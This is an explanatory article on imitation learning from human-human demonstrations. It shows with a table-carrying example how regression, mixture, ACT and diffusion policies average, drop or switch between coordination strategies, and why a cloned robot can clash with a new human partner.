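# Imitation learning from human-human demonstrations and the coordination strategies they contain

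## Learning one person's part from recordings of two people

In imitation learning, a robot or software agent learns a skill from recordings of people who have it. Most of the field deals with tasks that one person does alone. For tasks that take two people, such as carrying a sofa or handing over a tool, researchers can record a pair and train an agent to do what one of them did. The agent then takes that person's role with a new partner.

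A *human-human demonstration* is a recording of two people, called a *pair*, working together. They may use their own bodies, or one or both may control a robot or a video game character, such as a cook in *Overcooked*. The person who later works with the agent is its *partner*. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes.

The usual alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises until it earns a high reward, a number the designer assigns to good and bad outcomes. A good reward is hard to specify for joint work. For example, a reward for speed would count a trial as a success if a robot got its end of a table through a door quickly but pulled the other end out of its partner's hands. Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021), in *Co-GAIL*, record pairs of people partly to avoid this difficulty. They also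 point out that strategies robots develop with other robots may not match those of human users. Recordings of pairs contain the habits people already have when they carry things together, such as who goes first through a door and how long to wait.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 recordings of two people carrying a table past a pillar. The pair passes on one side (route A) in 60 recordings and on the other side (route B) in 40. Because both people are holding the same table, they take the same route in each recording. The researcher wants a robot that can take over one end.

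The experiment is made up, but Ng, Liu and Kennedy (2022) studied a real counterpart of its task, cooperative table-carrying. *It Takes Two* describes the task as hard partly because there are many possible strategies and each carrier must adapt instantly to the other. They trained a neural network on human demonstrations to predict a distribution over the team's future states, given the interaction so far.

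### The two-agent problem

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov game*, which extends the usual model of a single decision-maker to several. In the cooperative version for two, the world is in a state $s_t$ at each time step $t$. Person 1 chooses an action $a^1_t$ and person 2 simultaneously chooses an action $a^2_t$. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)$, and both people receive the same reward $R$, so they share a goal. In the table example, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the table and both carriers, and the position of the pillar. An action is a carrier's next movement.

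The reward belongs to the definition of the game, but the learner has no access to it. In the set-up of *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* (2021) the learner also cannot go back to the demonstrators or try anything out in the environment during training. It has only a dataset of $N$ demonstrations, each of them a sequence of states and action pairs:

$$\tau = (s_0, a^1_0, a^2_0,\; s_1, a^1_1, a^2_1,\; \dots,\; s_T)$$

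One person could not easily demonstrate both halves of such a sequence. *R2BC* (2025) presents a method for teams of robots in which a human demonstrates one agent at a time, because it assumes that a single human cannot steer the whole team well at once. When two people are recorded together, each can react to the other during the task.

The simplest way to use the dataset is *behaviour cloning*, which *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) credits to work by Pomerleau in 1991. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with observations as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers. Suppose the robot is to replace person 2. Its policy $\pi_\theta$, a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every action that person 2 might take after the observation $o^2_t$. Training searches for the parameters that minimise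 the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^{2,i}_t \mid o^{2,i}_t\right)$$

where $i$ numbers the recordings. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what person 2 really did. If the policy predicts one continuous action, with a fixed bell-shaped spread around it, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action.

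The observation $o^2_t$ may not include the full state. For example, a robot with a camera at its own end of the table might not see the other carrier's feet. The loss also has no separate term for person 1's actions, so they affect the policy only through their effect on the observation. Behaviour cloning can in principle recover the demonstrator's policy exactly, as *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, but it ignores the dynamics of the environment because the loss does not depend on where the robot's own actions would lead.

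A researcher can also learn both parts at once. A *co-policy* is one model, $\pi_\theta(a^1, a^2 \mid s)$, that outputs the actions of both members. In use, the robot carries out $a^2$ and discards the model's $a^1$, because a real person now supplies that half. The two approaches differ in what they can represent. The rules of probability split a co-policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a^1, a^2 \mid s) = \pi(a^1 \mid s)\;\pi(a^2 \mid s, a^1)$$

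The last factor describes what person 2 does in state $s$ given what person 1 is doing at that moment. Cloning person 2 alone yields only $\pi(a^2 \mid s)$, which averages person 2's behaviour over person 1's possible actions in that state.

Cloning the two members separately or jointly makes no difference if they choose independently of each other in any given state, and the errors in the two halves add up. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that if the cloning loss for each of $n$ agents is at most $\epsilon$, the loss for the joint policy is at most $n\epsilon$, or $2\epsilon$ for a pair. But two carriers who have settled on a route with a glance are not choosing independently, and two separately cloned halves lose the connection between their choices, however accurate each half is. A co-policy can keep the connection, but the robot benefits from it only as far as it can predict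 the partner's action, because the partner moves at the same moment and $a^1_t$ is not available as an input.

### Why recordings of the same task differ

A *strategy* is a way of coordinating that both partners must share, such as which route they take or which step of an assembly comes first. A *role* is the part one partner plays within a strategy. *Learning collaborative manipulation tasks by demonstration using a haptic interface* (Calinon, Evrard and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a leader, who plans the motion, from a follower, who reacts to that plan. These are roles, whereas "the front carrier leads" is a strategy because it works only if the rear carrier follows.

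Some choices in a joint task are not strategies in this sense. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to respond to each coloured block that a person places with a matching block of its own. When the person places a purple block, the robot may take either of two colours. The person and robot don't have to agree on the colour beforehand, so a policy can choose it at random without harm.

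Two recordings of the same task will differ even when they start from the same position. A simplified formula separates three reasons:

$$a^2_t = f(o^2_t, z) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $z$ is the strategy the pair is using, $o^2_t$ is what person 2 observes, including person 1's recent movements, and $\varepsilon_t$ is error.

Different values of $z$ correspond to different shared strategies, such as taking route A or route B. The strategy may not be visible in the state, because the carriers' positions and speeds may be the same in both groups of recordings until they begin to turn. A good agent could take either route and would take the one its partner is taking.

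A person's actions vary in response to differences in $o^2_t$. The rear carrier slows down because the front carrier has slowed down. In the boxing recordings used in *Learning Responsive Robot Behavior by Imitation* (Ben Amor, Vogt and colleagues, 2013), the defender raises a hand to different heights depending on the height of the punch. The agent has to learn this variation, which looks like inconsistency only when the observation leaves out its cause. When the paper's model described a defensive movement by the two people's current postures alone, the postures on the way into the defensive stance fell on the same points as those on the way out, so a robot would have reacted identically to both. Adding the attacker's joint angles from the previous 20 time steps separated the two phases.

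The remaining term, $\varepsilon_t$, covers errors, such as a hand slipping or someone misjudging the gap. *R2BC* calls demonstrations with such errors "noisily-optimal". Averaging over many recordings is useful for removing slips, but it is a bad way to treat a choice of route.

Errors, responses to the partner and choices of route are hard to separate in real data. When one carrier slips, the other corrects for it, so one person's error causes the other's response. A small step to the side may be a stumble or the start of route B. The movements that follow help to tell these two apart, since a choice of route shows in both carriers' movements until they have passed the pillar, while a stumble starts with one person and usually dies away.

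### From motion capture to large neural policies

Calinon and colleagues taught a full-size humanoid robot, HRP-2, to lift a beam with a person while keeping it horizontal. The person held one end of the beam, and a teacher steered the robot's right arm through a haptic device, a handle that passed the forces at the robot's gripper back to the teacher's hand. The experimenters decided in advance who would lead. In five demonstrations the teacher kept his eyes closed and the other person started and ended the lift, so the robot followed. In five more the other person wore a blindfold and the robot led.

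They then fitted a separate hidden Markov model to each role. Each of these statistical models divided the movement into a few unobserved phases and described how position, velocity and force were related in each phase. The relation between force and velocity differed between the start, middle and end of the lift. A controller with a constant ratio between the two, a common design at the time, could not have reproduced this change. In simulation, the robot in the follower role stayed still while an artificial user hesitated, and joined in once the user began to lift.

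That study left tests on a real robot for later. Evrard, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2009) ran them on HRP-2 in *Teaching physical collaborative tasks*, again with training data in which one side only led and the other only followed. When users who had received no instructions about roles lifted the object with the robot, it switched automatically between the leading and following behaviour it had learned. The team presented these results as preliminary. They give some support to the idea that one robot can hold several roles, but the training data was unusually tidy because the role in every demonstration was known, which is not the case when pairs work as they please.

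Ben Amor and colleagues used motion capture of two people, with no robot in the recordings. Some of the data came from a public library and the rest from their own sessions with two Kinect depth cameras. The recordings covered boxing, martial arts, high fives and handing over a book. From them, they learned a mapping from one person's movements to the other's, which a small humanoid robot called NAO used to respond to a live person. They compared two algorithms. One compressed the movements of both bodies into a few dimensions and treated the robot's joint angles as missing values to fill in. The other was a hidden Markov model in which each hidden phase generated the postures of both people.

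Both methods were trained only on high and low punches, then tested on a punch at middle height. The compression method produced a sensible defence. The hidden Markov model switched back and forth between its high and low defences, so the robot's simulated hand swung up and down with growing amplitude. Either defence was good in itself, and the model kept switching because the input was unfamiliar, not because demonstrators had disagreed. Ben Amor and colleagues also noted that their recordings did not include the forces two people exert on each other or objects they hold together, such as a box, and these make up most of the task of carrying a table.

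In *Learning human-robot interactions from human-human demonstrations (with applications in Lego rocket assembly)*, Vogt, Stepputtis and colleagues (2016) used motion capture of two people and represented their bodies with an interaction mesh, which preserves the spatial relations between them and the timing of their movements. By 2017, this line of work had reached multi-step assembly tasks in which the robot adjusted to changes in the hand-over position and the speed of the work.

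Neural networks gradually replaced these compact models. In *Learn from Human Teams* (2021), one participant gave gesture commands of their own design, and a second, playing the robot's part, moved an object accordingly. A network then learned from the recorded object motion how to respond. In *Diffusion Co-Policy for Synergistic Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Ng, Liu and Kennedy (2023) returned to table-carrying with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. They chose it partly because it can represent several distinct courses of action at once.

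Later work on humanoid robots has made recordings of two people easier to reuse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, argue that such recordings are plentiful, whereas teleoperating a humanoid beside a person is slow, expensive and possibly unsafe. But a robot's proportions differ from a person's, so if it copies a person's joint angles, its hand can miss the other person's in a handshake. Their method for converting the recordings into robot motion therefore preserves the distances between points on the two bodies. With a contact threshold of 20 centimetres, it scored 0.76 for reproducing the original contacts (1 would be perfect), against 0.70 for the best of the older methods they tested. Huang and colleagues report that even with the converted data, conventional imitation learning tended to produce an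 "average" motion with poor timing, so they built a policy that determines when to act separately from where. Their numerical comparisons come from simulation, and the trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid show only that the policy can run on it.

*HumiMimic* (October 2026) expands the available training data by taking ordinary videos of two people and replacing one of them with a humanoid. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (October 2026) reduces sensor requirements with a policy that learns from motion capture of pairs, then runs on the robot's own depth camera while predicting the partner's motion.

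The largest networks in this line are vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on images and text and then learn robot control from many manipulation tasks. Xu and colleagues adapted one of them, π0.5, to joint assembly. They used a recording set-up similar to one from 2009, in which one person sat at the table as the collaborator while a second steered the robot arm. After training on 100 demonstrations, π0.5 completed every step in all ten trials of a small chair assembly with a collaborator who had not appeared in the training data. A smaller network without the general pretraining completed only half of its trials. The chair can be assembled seat first or back first, and the robot has to bring the right tool for whichever part the person starts with. The demonstrations were balanced between the two orders, but the smaller network succeeded in only one of them. Xu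 and colleagues see this as a sign that pretraining helps with collaboration, which is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design, and each was tested in only ten trials.

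## How conflicting strategies in the data become inconsistent behaviour

A policy can fail to reproduce a strategy even when the recordings contain many examples of it, as Xu and colleagues' smaller network did with one of two assembly orders. It can also blend two strategies or alternate between them. The outcome depends largely on how the policy handles a *multimodal action distribution*, in which several distinct actions are likely in the same observed situation. Each group of similar actions is a *mode*.

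In the table example, all 100 recordings look alike until somebody turns. Let $a$ be the sideways direction of person 2's next step, with $-1$ for route A, $+1$ for route B and $0$ for straight ahead into the pillar. The training data for this moment contain 60 values of $-1$ and 40 of $+1$. To see what the policy does on its own, assume for now that the table goes wherever the robot steers it.

### Averaging, picking and resampling

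A regression policy outputs a single action $m$ for each observation, and training usually minimises the squared error. In front of the pillar, the expected error is

$$J(m) = 0.6\,(-1-m)^2 + 0.4\,(1-m)^2 = m^2 + 0.4m + 1$$

The derivative of the error, $2m + 0.4$, is zero at $m = -0.2$, which steers the table almost straight at the pillar. No pair in the data moved like this. The error at $-0.2$ is 0.96, compared with 1.6 for always taking route A and 2.4 for always taking route B, so training favours steering into the pillar over committing to either route.

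The same thing happens with any distribution of actions, because the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\!\left[(a-m)^2 \mid o\right] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) + \left(E[a \mid o] - m\right)^2$$

The policy cannot change the variance, so its best output is the conditional mean, $E[a \mid o]$. More recordings only make its estimate of that mean more precise.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, by Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), gives a physical example in which a surgical robot learned to grasp tissue from demonstrations of two methods. The regression policy averaged the two methods and failed every trial. Averaging is harmless when the values in between also work, as they might for the height at which two people hand over a book.

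Training with absolute instead of squared error makes the policy output the median of the data. The expected error for any $m$ between the two routes is then $1 + 0.2m$, which is smallest at $m = -1$, so the policy always takes route A. A policy that estimates the probability of each action and picks the most likely one also always takes route A. Both policies are consistent, but they ignore what the other 40 pairs did, and a very small difference in the data can decide the route. With 49 recordings of route A and 51 of route B, the robot would always take route B.

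A third option is to sample, choosing $-1$ with probability 0.6 and $+1$ with probability 0.4. This matches the data exactly at every time step. But if the policy samples afresh at each step, it sticks to one route over five independent draws with a probability of only

$$0.6^5 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.078 + 0.010 \approx 0.09$$

Consecutive draws differ 48% of the time, so the robot changes direction about twice in five steps on average. The behaviour cloning loss does not penalise these changes because it scores each step separately.

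The draws are independent only until the observation reveals the route. Once the table has moved clearly to one side, nearly all the recordings that look similar come from one route, and the policy gives that route a probability close to 1. The number of draws before this point depends on how often the policy decides. At ten decisions a second, half a second of ambiguity allows five draws. Steps in opposite directions cancel out, which keeps the table near the middle and prolongs the ambiguity.

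### Policies that can represent several actions

A *mixture-density* policy outputs several bell curves instead of one action:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(o)\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(a;\, \mu_k(o), \sigma_k^2(o)\right)$$

In front of the pillar, a well-trained policy of this kind has one curve centred on $-1$ with weight 0.6 and another centred on $+1$ with weight 0.4. The designer must choose the number of curves, $K$, in advance. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) uses a related approach in which the network predicts one of a set of discrete action groups. Either kind of policy can represent both routes, but can also switch between them if it samples at every step.

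*Variational* policies add a hidden variable meant to account for differences the observation does not explain. The best-known example in robotics is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. During training, an encoder compresses the recorded chunk into a "style variable" $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the chunk from $z$ and the observation. Ideally, $z$ would encode which route the pair took.

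When the robot is in use, the encoder has no recorded future to compress. Implementations of ACT therefore set $z$ to zero, as *PGDG* (2026) describes, so each observation produces exactly one chunk. If $z$ distinguished the routes in training, zero may correspond to neither of them. If the decoder learned to ignore $z$, the policy is ordinary regression.

Datres and colleagues explain why a decoder might ignore it. The training loss includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for information about the action that $z$ carries beyond what the observation already gives. Telling apart $K$ equally common strategies without error takes $\log K$ units of information, called nats when the logarithm is natural. A 60/40 split takes

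$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

so the penalty for recording the route is at least $0.67\beta$. A model that ignores $z$ avoids the penalty and pays with a worse reconstruction. If $\beta$ is large enough, ignoring $z$ gives the lower total. Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default of $\beta = 10$ is likely to produce policies with a single mode. In their simulated navigation tasks, raising $\beta$ drained the information from $z$ and eventually brought the success rate close to zero. Keeping $\beta$ below the theoretical limit did not guarantee success either, since several runs below it still failed to recover the routes.

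*Diffusion* policies, such as the one Ng and colleagues used for table-carrying, are another option. The closely related *flow-matching* policies also start from random numbers, but learn a velocity that carries each starting point to an action. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that the flow-matching loss is also a squared error, so it averages too, but over velocities. The policy can still produce different actions from different starting points. For the table, 60% of starting points should lead to route A and 40% to route B.

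A neural network is a continuous function, so its output can't jump from $-1$ to $+1$ between those two sets of starting points, and some starting points lead to values in between. Suppose a single number $u$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, determines the route, with values below about 0.25 leading to A. If the output can change by at most 20 for each unit of $u$, the change from $-1$ to $+1$ takes up at least 0.1 units of $u$, and about 4% of draws give an output between the two routes. That share rises to about 37% if the output can change by at most 2 per unit.

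Datres and colleagues observed this trade-off in flow policies. On navigation tasks with two and four valid routes, the policies were very sensitive to their starting noise and succeeded in 100% and 99% of trials. On two tasks with 16 routes, the policies were less sensitive and still produced nearly every route, but they succeeded in only 47% and 41% of trials. About half of the starting points tested between routes led to invalid paths.

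| Policy | Action in front of the pillar if training works | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with squared error | $-0.2$ every time | Steers at the pillar |
| Most likely action | $-1$ every time | Never takes route B |
| Mixture, sampled at each step | $-1$ (60%) or $+1$ (40%) | Switches between routes |
| ACT with $z = 0$ | One fixed chunk | Drops a route or blends both |
| Diffusion or flow, sampled per chunk | $-1$ (60%) or $+1$ (40%) throughout a chunk | Switches between chunks or lands between routes |

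### Keeping to one choice

*Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) notes that a demonstrator's choice of route lasts for many time steps and may differ in the next demonstration. A policy that samples its actions therefore needs some way to keep following the route it has chosen.

Action chunking replaces several draws with one, so a robot that executes five steps from each chunk keeps to one route for those five steps. It can still switch routes when the next chunk begins. *SEAM* (2026) describes how two consecutive chunks, generated from independent noise, can follow incompatible modes even when the observations are similar. If the ambiguity in front of the pillar lasts for ten steps, two five-step chunks follow the same route with a probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

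A ten-step chunk would avoid the second draw, but the robot could not react to anything new until the chunk ended. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off and got the best results on most of their tasks by executing eight steps before predicting again. The best number of steps to execute can also change during a task, so *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) keeps candidate actions from several earlier predictions and chooses among them at each step.

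A policy with observation history receives the last few observations as well as the current one, so it can detect that the table has been drifting left. In the recordings, a leftward drift is nearly always followed by more of route A. Once the table has clearly moved, the earlier observations therefore indicate which route to continue, which the current observation alone does not. History doesn't help with the first choice of route, because the table hasn't moved yet.

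Designers can also change the random starting point. *WarmPrior* (2026) biases it so that successive predictions tend to agree. Narrowing the spread of starting points gives more consistency but less variety. Jia and colleagues mix random noise with the robot's recent actions, in proportions that a small network sets for each situation. They reason that a robot needs variety at a junction but not in a narrow passage, where there is only one way to go. On four real-robot tasks, including picking up a cup by its handle or its rim, their method raised the average success rate by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut the time per prediction by 83.20%.

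Chunks may also help for other reasons. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with "delayed" policies, which do not explicitly tie consecutive actions together. The delayed policies did as well or better, so chunking's benefit there did not come from consistency over time. But Datres and colleagues estimate that the LIBERO data contain an average of only about 1.03 modes, or distinct courses of action, per situation, so chunks had little inconsistency to prevent.

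### Results with one operator and with several

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) was an early large test of mixed human data and introduced the robomimic datasets. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control. For most tasks, six operators of varying skill also recorded 50 each. The operators worked alone, so their data mix personal habits rather than shared strategies.

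The team trained behaviour cloning policies with and without a memory of past observations. The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over the best result from each of three training runs.

| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
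| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

On the nut task, the success rate of the policy without memory fell by 26 percentage points when it learned from six operators, even though it had 100 more demonstrations. The policy with memory lost only 6 points. When Mandlekar and colleagues made the policy with memory predict a single action instead of a mixture, its success rate on the six-operator hammer data fell by 58% in relative terms.

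They attribute the lower scores on six-operator data to both poor demonstrations and multiple strategies, but their experiment cannot fully separate the two. Operator skill clearly matters, since on the nut task the policy without memory succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators and 22.0% when trained on 100 from the two worst. Adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best ones lowered that policy's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the rate of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Memory therefore made mixed data more useful, but this could be because the policy kept track of the operator's approach or because it coped better with hesitation and mistakes.

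Two years later, Chi and colleagues tested their diffusion policy on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. They attributed much of this to the policy's ability to represent several modes. In *Push-T*, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on either side. From one chosen state, the diffusion policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side in each attempt. A mixture policy with memory favoured one side, and a Behavior Transformer did not keep to either.

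On robomimic's hammer task, the convolutional version of the diffusion policy had an average success rate of 82% over its last ten saved versions with one-operator data and 46% with six-operator data. The mixture policy fell from 47% to 20%. The diffusion policy did better on both datasets but lost more percentage points with the six-operator data.

### Why generative policies succeed

Chi and colleagues compared methods that differed in more than their output distributions. For example, their diffusion policy controlled the robot's position, while the baselines controlled its velocity. Each used the setting in which it performed best. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on 28 benchmarks, training flow-matching and regression policies with the same neural networks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful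 of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision.

They then tested whether those advantages came from representing several modes.

- They sampled many actions from trained flow policies in situations that looked ambiguous, such as the symmetry axis of the T in *Push-T*. The samples formed a single cluster each time, and in *Push-T* they all went to one side.
- They had the robot execute the average of 64 sampled actions. In the table example, this would usually send it into the pillar. On *Push-T*, success fell only from 97% to 95%, and on a difficult tool-hanging task from 80% to 76%.
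- They collected new demonstrations from a policy with its randomness switched off, so that no situation had more than one correct action. Flow matching still beat regression, 72% to 64%. With the original human data, the scores were 78% and 58%.

In the last test, the gap shrank from 20 points to 8 once the data had no variety, so the older explanation may be partly right. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden multimodality may remain in the human data. But they built a policy that refines its action in two steps, with noise added only during training. It always gives the same action for the same observation, and it performed about as well as flow matching. They conclude that the advantage comes mainly from combining stepwise refinement with training noise.

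This is good evidence about the benchmarks, but they contain few points where the demonstrations clearly diverge. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes by grouping the actions that follow similar observations. For sequences of 30 actions, they got about 1.0 for *Push-T* and 1.2 for a simulated kitchen. The tissue-grasping data scored 2.3, and regression failed completely on it. If pairs split 60/40 in front of a pillar, their recordings resemble the tissue data more than *Push-T*. However, none of the studies in this dispute tested recordings of pairs.

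Pan and colleagues' explanation for the single clusters does apply to pairs. Camera images and joint positions contain so many numbers that two recordings almost never include the same observation. Each observation therefore comes with one action, so a policy can fit the data by learning to switch actions abruptly between neighbouring observations. In the kitchen benchmark, where people did the subtasks in different orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did. A regression policy trained on the table data might likewise go left when the table starts a centimetre further forward and right when it doesn't. It would seem to choose at random, although the same observation would always lead to the same action.

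Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this explanation directly on an artificial task with four equally likely kinds of correct action, or modes. They used 1,000 training examples at first. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the diffusion policy memorised a single mode per observation, and drawing 100 samples from it instead of 10 barely increased the number of modes it reached. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it reproduced all four modes evenly. The policy trained on one action per observation caught up when given 100,000 examples. A hundred table recordings, with one action at each moment, are probably too few to prevent a policy from memorising in this way.

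### How strategies get lost

All of these effects are worst for rare strategies. Suppose 5 out of 100 pairs took a third route, C. A policy that picks the most likely action never takes C. One that samples at every step has a $0.05^5$ chance of choosing C five times in a row, or about 3 in 10 million. Sampling once per five-step chunk raises this to 1 in 20. Even then, the policy has only five recordings to learn from about how to continue.

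A variational policy is also less likely to record a rare strategy. For two groups of actions a distance $d$ apart, with a share $p$ in the smaller group, knowing the group reduces the squared error by $p(1-p)d^2$. This reduction is $0.24d^2$ for a 60/40 split and about $0.05d^2$ for a 95/5 split, a fivefold drop. The information needed to record the group falls by a factor of only about 3.4, from 0.67 to 0.20 nats. A penalty on that information can therefore be weak enough to preserve the common split but still erase the rare one. Methods that infer which strategy is in use, such as Co-GAIL, can recover some rare strategies.

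Making every strategy equally common in the training data does not guarantee that a policy will use them all. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot could rotate a T-shaped block clockwise or counterclockwise, and every training batch contained both directions in equal numbers. In all ten training runs, the resulting diffusion policy used one direction almost exclusively. That direction varied between runs, although only the random seed had changed. Two robots trained on the same balanced table recordings could therefore take opposite routes, even if each robot is consistent on its own.

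## What goes wrong when the agent takes one person's place

Once a person holds the other end, the robot no longer controls the table's path alone. A robot that keeps to route A regardless of what its partner does will fail if the partner is just as fixed on route B. Accurate prediction does not prevent this, because the behaviour cloning loss doesn't involve the new partner and only compares the robot's actions with those of person 2, who was working with the recorded person 1.

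A robot can predict people's actions accurately and still work poorly with a partner, for four reasons. In the recordings, the two people's choices depended on each other, whereas the robot and its partner choose separately. The robot may not receive the speech, glances or other cues that people use to agree. The partner also reacts to the robot's errors, so the two can drift into situations that the recordings don't cover. Finally, the robot and the partner may each wait for the other to lead.

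### Matching choices made independently

A well-trained clone of person 2 that samples its route once takes route A with probability 0.6. Suppose the partner takes route A equally often, but decides independently of the robot. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Partner takes A | Partner takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes A | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Robot takes B | 0.24 | 0.16 |

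The robot and the partner clash with a probability of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, even though each chooses the routes exactly as often as people did in the data and no recorded pair ever clashed.

Two joint policies can agree completely on what each agent does and still differ in which actions go together, as *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* points out. The paper separates these two parts with a *copula*, a function that contains only the dependence between variables. For continuous actions,

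$$\pi(a^1, a^2 \mid s) = \pi_1(a^1 \mid s)\;\pi_2(a^2 \mid s)\; c\big(F_1(a^1 \mid s),\, F_2(a^2 \mid s)\big)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the cumulative distributions of the two actions and $c$ is the density of the copula. If the agents choose independently, $c$ equals 1 everywhere. The table example has only two routes, so a simple ratio can play the part of $c$. It is 0.6/0.36 ≈ 1.67 when both take route A, 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 when both take route B, and 0 when they differ. Cloning the two people separately sets all these ratios to 1.

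If the robot guessed the partner's route at random and then matched its guess, the probability of a clash would still be 0.48, because it would guess A 60% of the time whatever the live partner had decided. The copula method avoids clashes among simulated agents by drawing all their actions together, but it cannot draw the actions of a person at the other end of a table.

More generally, if the robot takes route A with probability $q$ and the partner does so with probability $p$, then

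$$P(\text{clash}) = q(1-p) + (1-q)\,p$$

| Partner | Robot samples 60/40 | Robot always takes A | Robot always takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A six times in ten | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Takes B nine times in ten | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For a given partner, the formula is linear in $q$, so one of the two fixed routes is always at least as good as sampling, but the robot must be able to identify which one. Always taking route A is the best fixed rule for the average person in the dataset, but it works very badly for someone who prefers route B.

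An average clash rate can hide differences between partners. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always take route A and the rest always take route B. A robot that always takes route A has an average clash rate of 0.40, but never clashes with the first group and always clashes with the second. These calculations also assume that the robot chooses one route and keeps to it. If it averages the routes or resamples at every step, it can fail even with a partner who is willing to go either way.

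Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, divide coordination into "strategy agreement" and "strategy fine-tuning". For the table, agreement means taking the same side of the pillar, and fine-tuning means turning at a compatible speed. In their study, teams of artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset could fail to settle on the same strategy, even when the data covered every good one. *CODA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about data that cover each agent's individual actions well.

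A robot with a human partner has an easier problem in one respect. Barde and colleagues note that if the partner's behaviour is fixed, the learner only has to identify the team strategy and adopt it. A real partner's behaviour is not completely fixed, though, since someone who notices the robot going left may go left too.

### Cues the robot does not receive

The recorded carriers chose the same route every time, so something must have told each of them what the other was going to do. Call this cue $c$. It could be a word, a glance or a pull on the table. A robot that cannot observe $c$ has to average over it:

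$$\pi(a^2 \mid o) = \sum_c \pi(a^2 \mid o, c)\; p(c \mid o)$$

Person 2 saw the glance, so the route was practically certain to them. Without the glance, the best possible prediction is 60/40, and the expected loss at that moment cannot fall below 0.67 nats, even with more recordings.

Le, Yue and colleagues tried to recover this kind of hidden information from recordings of team sports in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2017). Their method inferred the players' roles while learning their individual policies, and it imitated the players substantially better than conventional methods. In a live task, the robot would still need evidence of the current strategy early enough to act on it.

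When two people carry something together, they feel part of this evidence through their hands. In *Estimating Human Intent for Physical Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (2017), 20 pairs of people carried a table-like board with handles. Only the leader could see the tablet that showed where to go. In half of the tasks, the experimenters also blindfolded the follower and banned talking, so the follower had to work out the direction from the board's movement and the forces at the handles. A robot that learned the follower's role from video alone would have no data on those forces.

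A robot that does sense force can follow quite closely. In *H2-COMPACT* (2025), a humanoid used touch and force cues to follow a person carrying the other end of an object. Its path deviated by an average of 0.129 metres and the average follower force was 16.2 newtons, compared with 0.111 metres and 17.4 newtons for human followers. The trips took more than twice as long, which the paper attributes to the robot's speed limit of 0.8 metres per second. But the person always led, so these results do not show whether the robot could have helped choose a route.

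Sometimes the cue is missing from the recording. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded people working beside two robot arms that a second person controlled remotely. Both people knew the order of the steps, so the operator could start reaching for an object from memory before the other person had pointed to it. A policy can't learn when to move from such a recording, because nothing in it explains why the arm moved when it did.

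A cue can also be present but redundant. In an early version of the data, the person pointed as soon as the robot received its instruction, and the trained policy began to move before the gesture appeared. Song and colleagues then varied the delay before pointing. The new policy waited up to four minutes for the gesture, although no delay in the data exceeded 30 seconds. They made these observations during development and report no controlled comparison.

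### Errors that the partner responds to

A robot that works alone can end up in situations that its training data doesn't cover, a problem known as *distribution shift*. A small error puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where its next error is likely to be larger. A human partner adds a second way for this to happen, because the person responds to the robot's error and the robot must then respond to the person.

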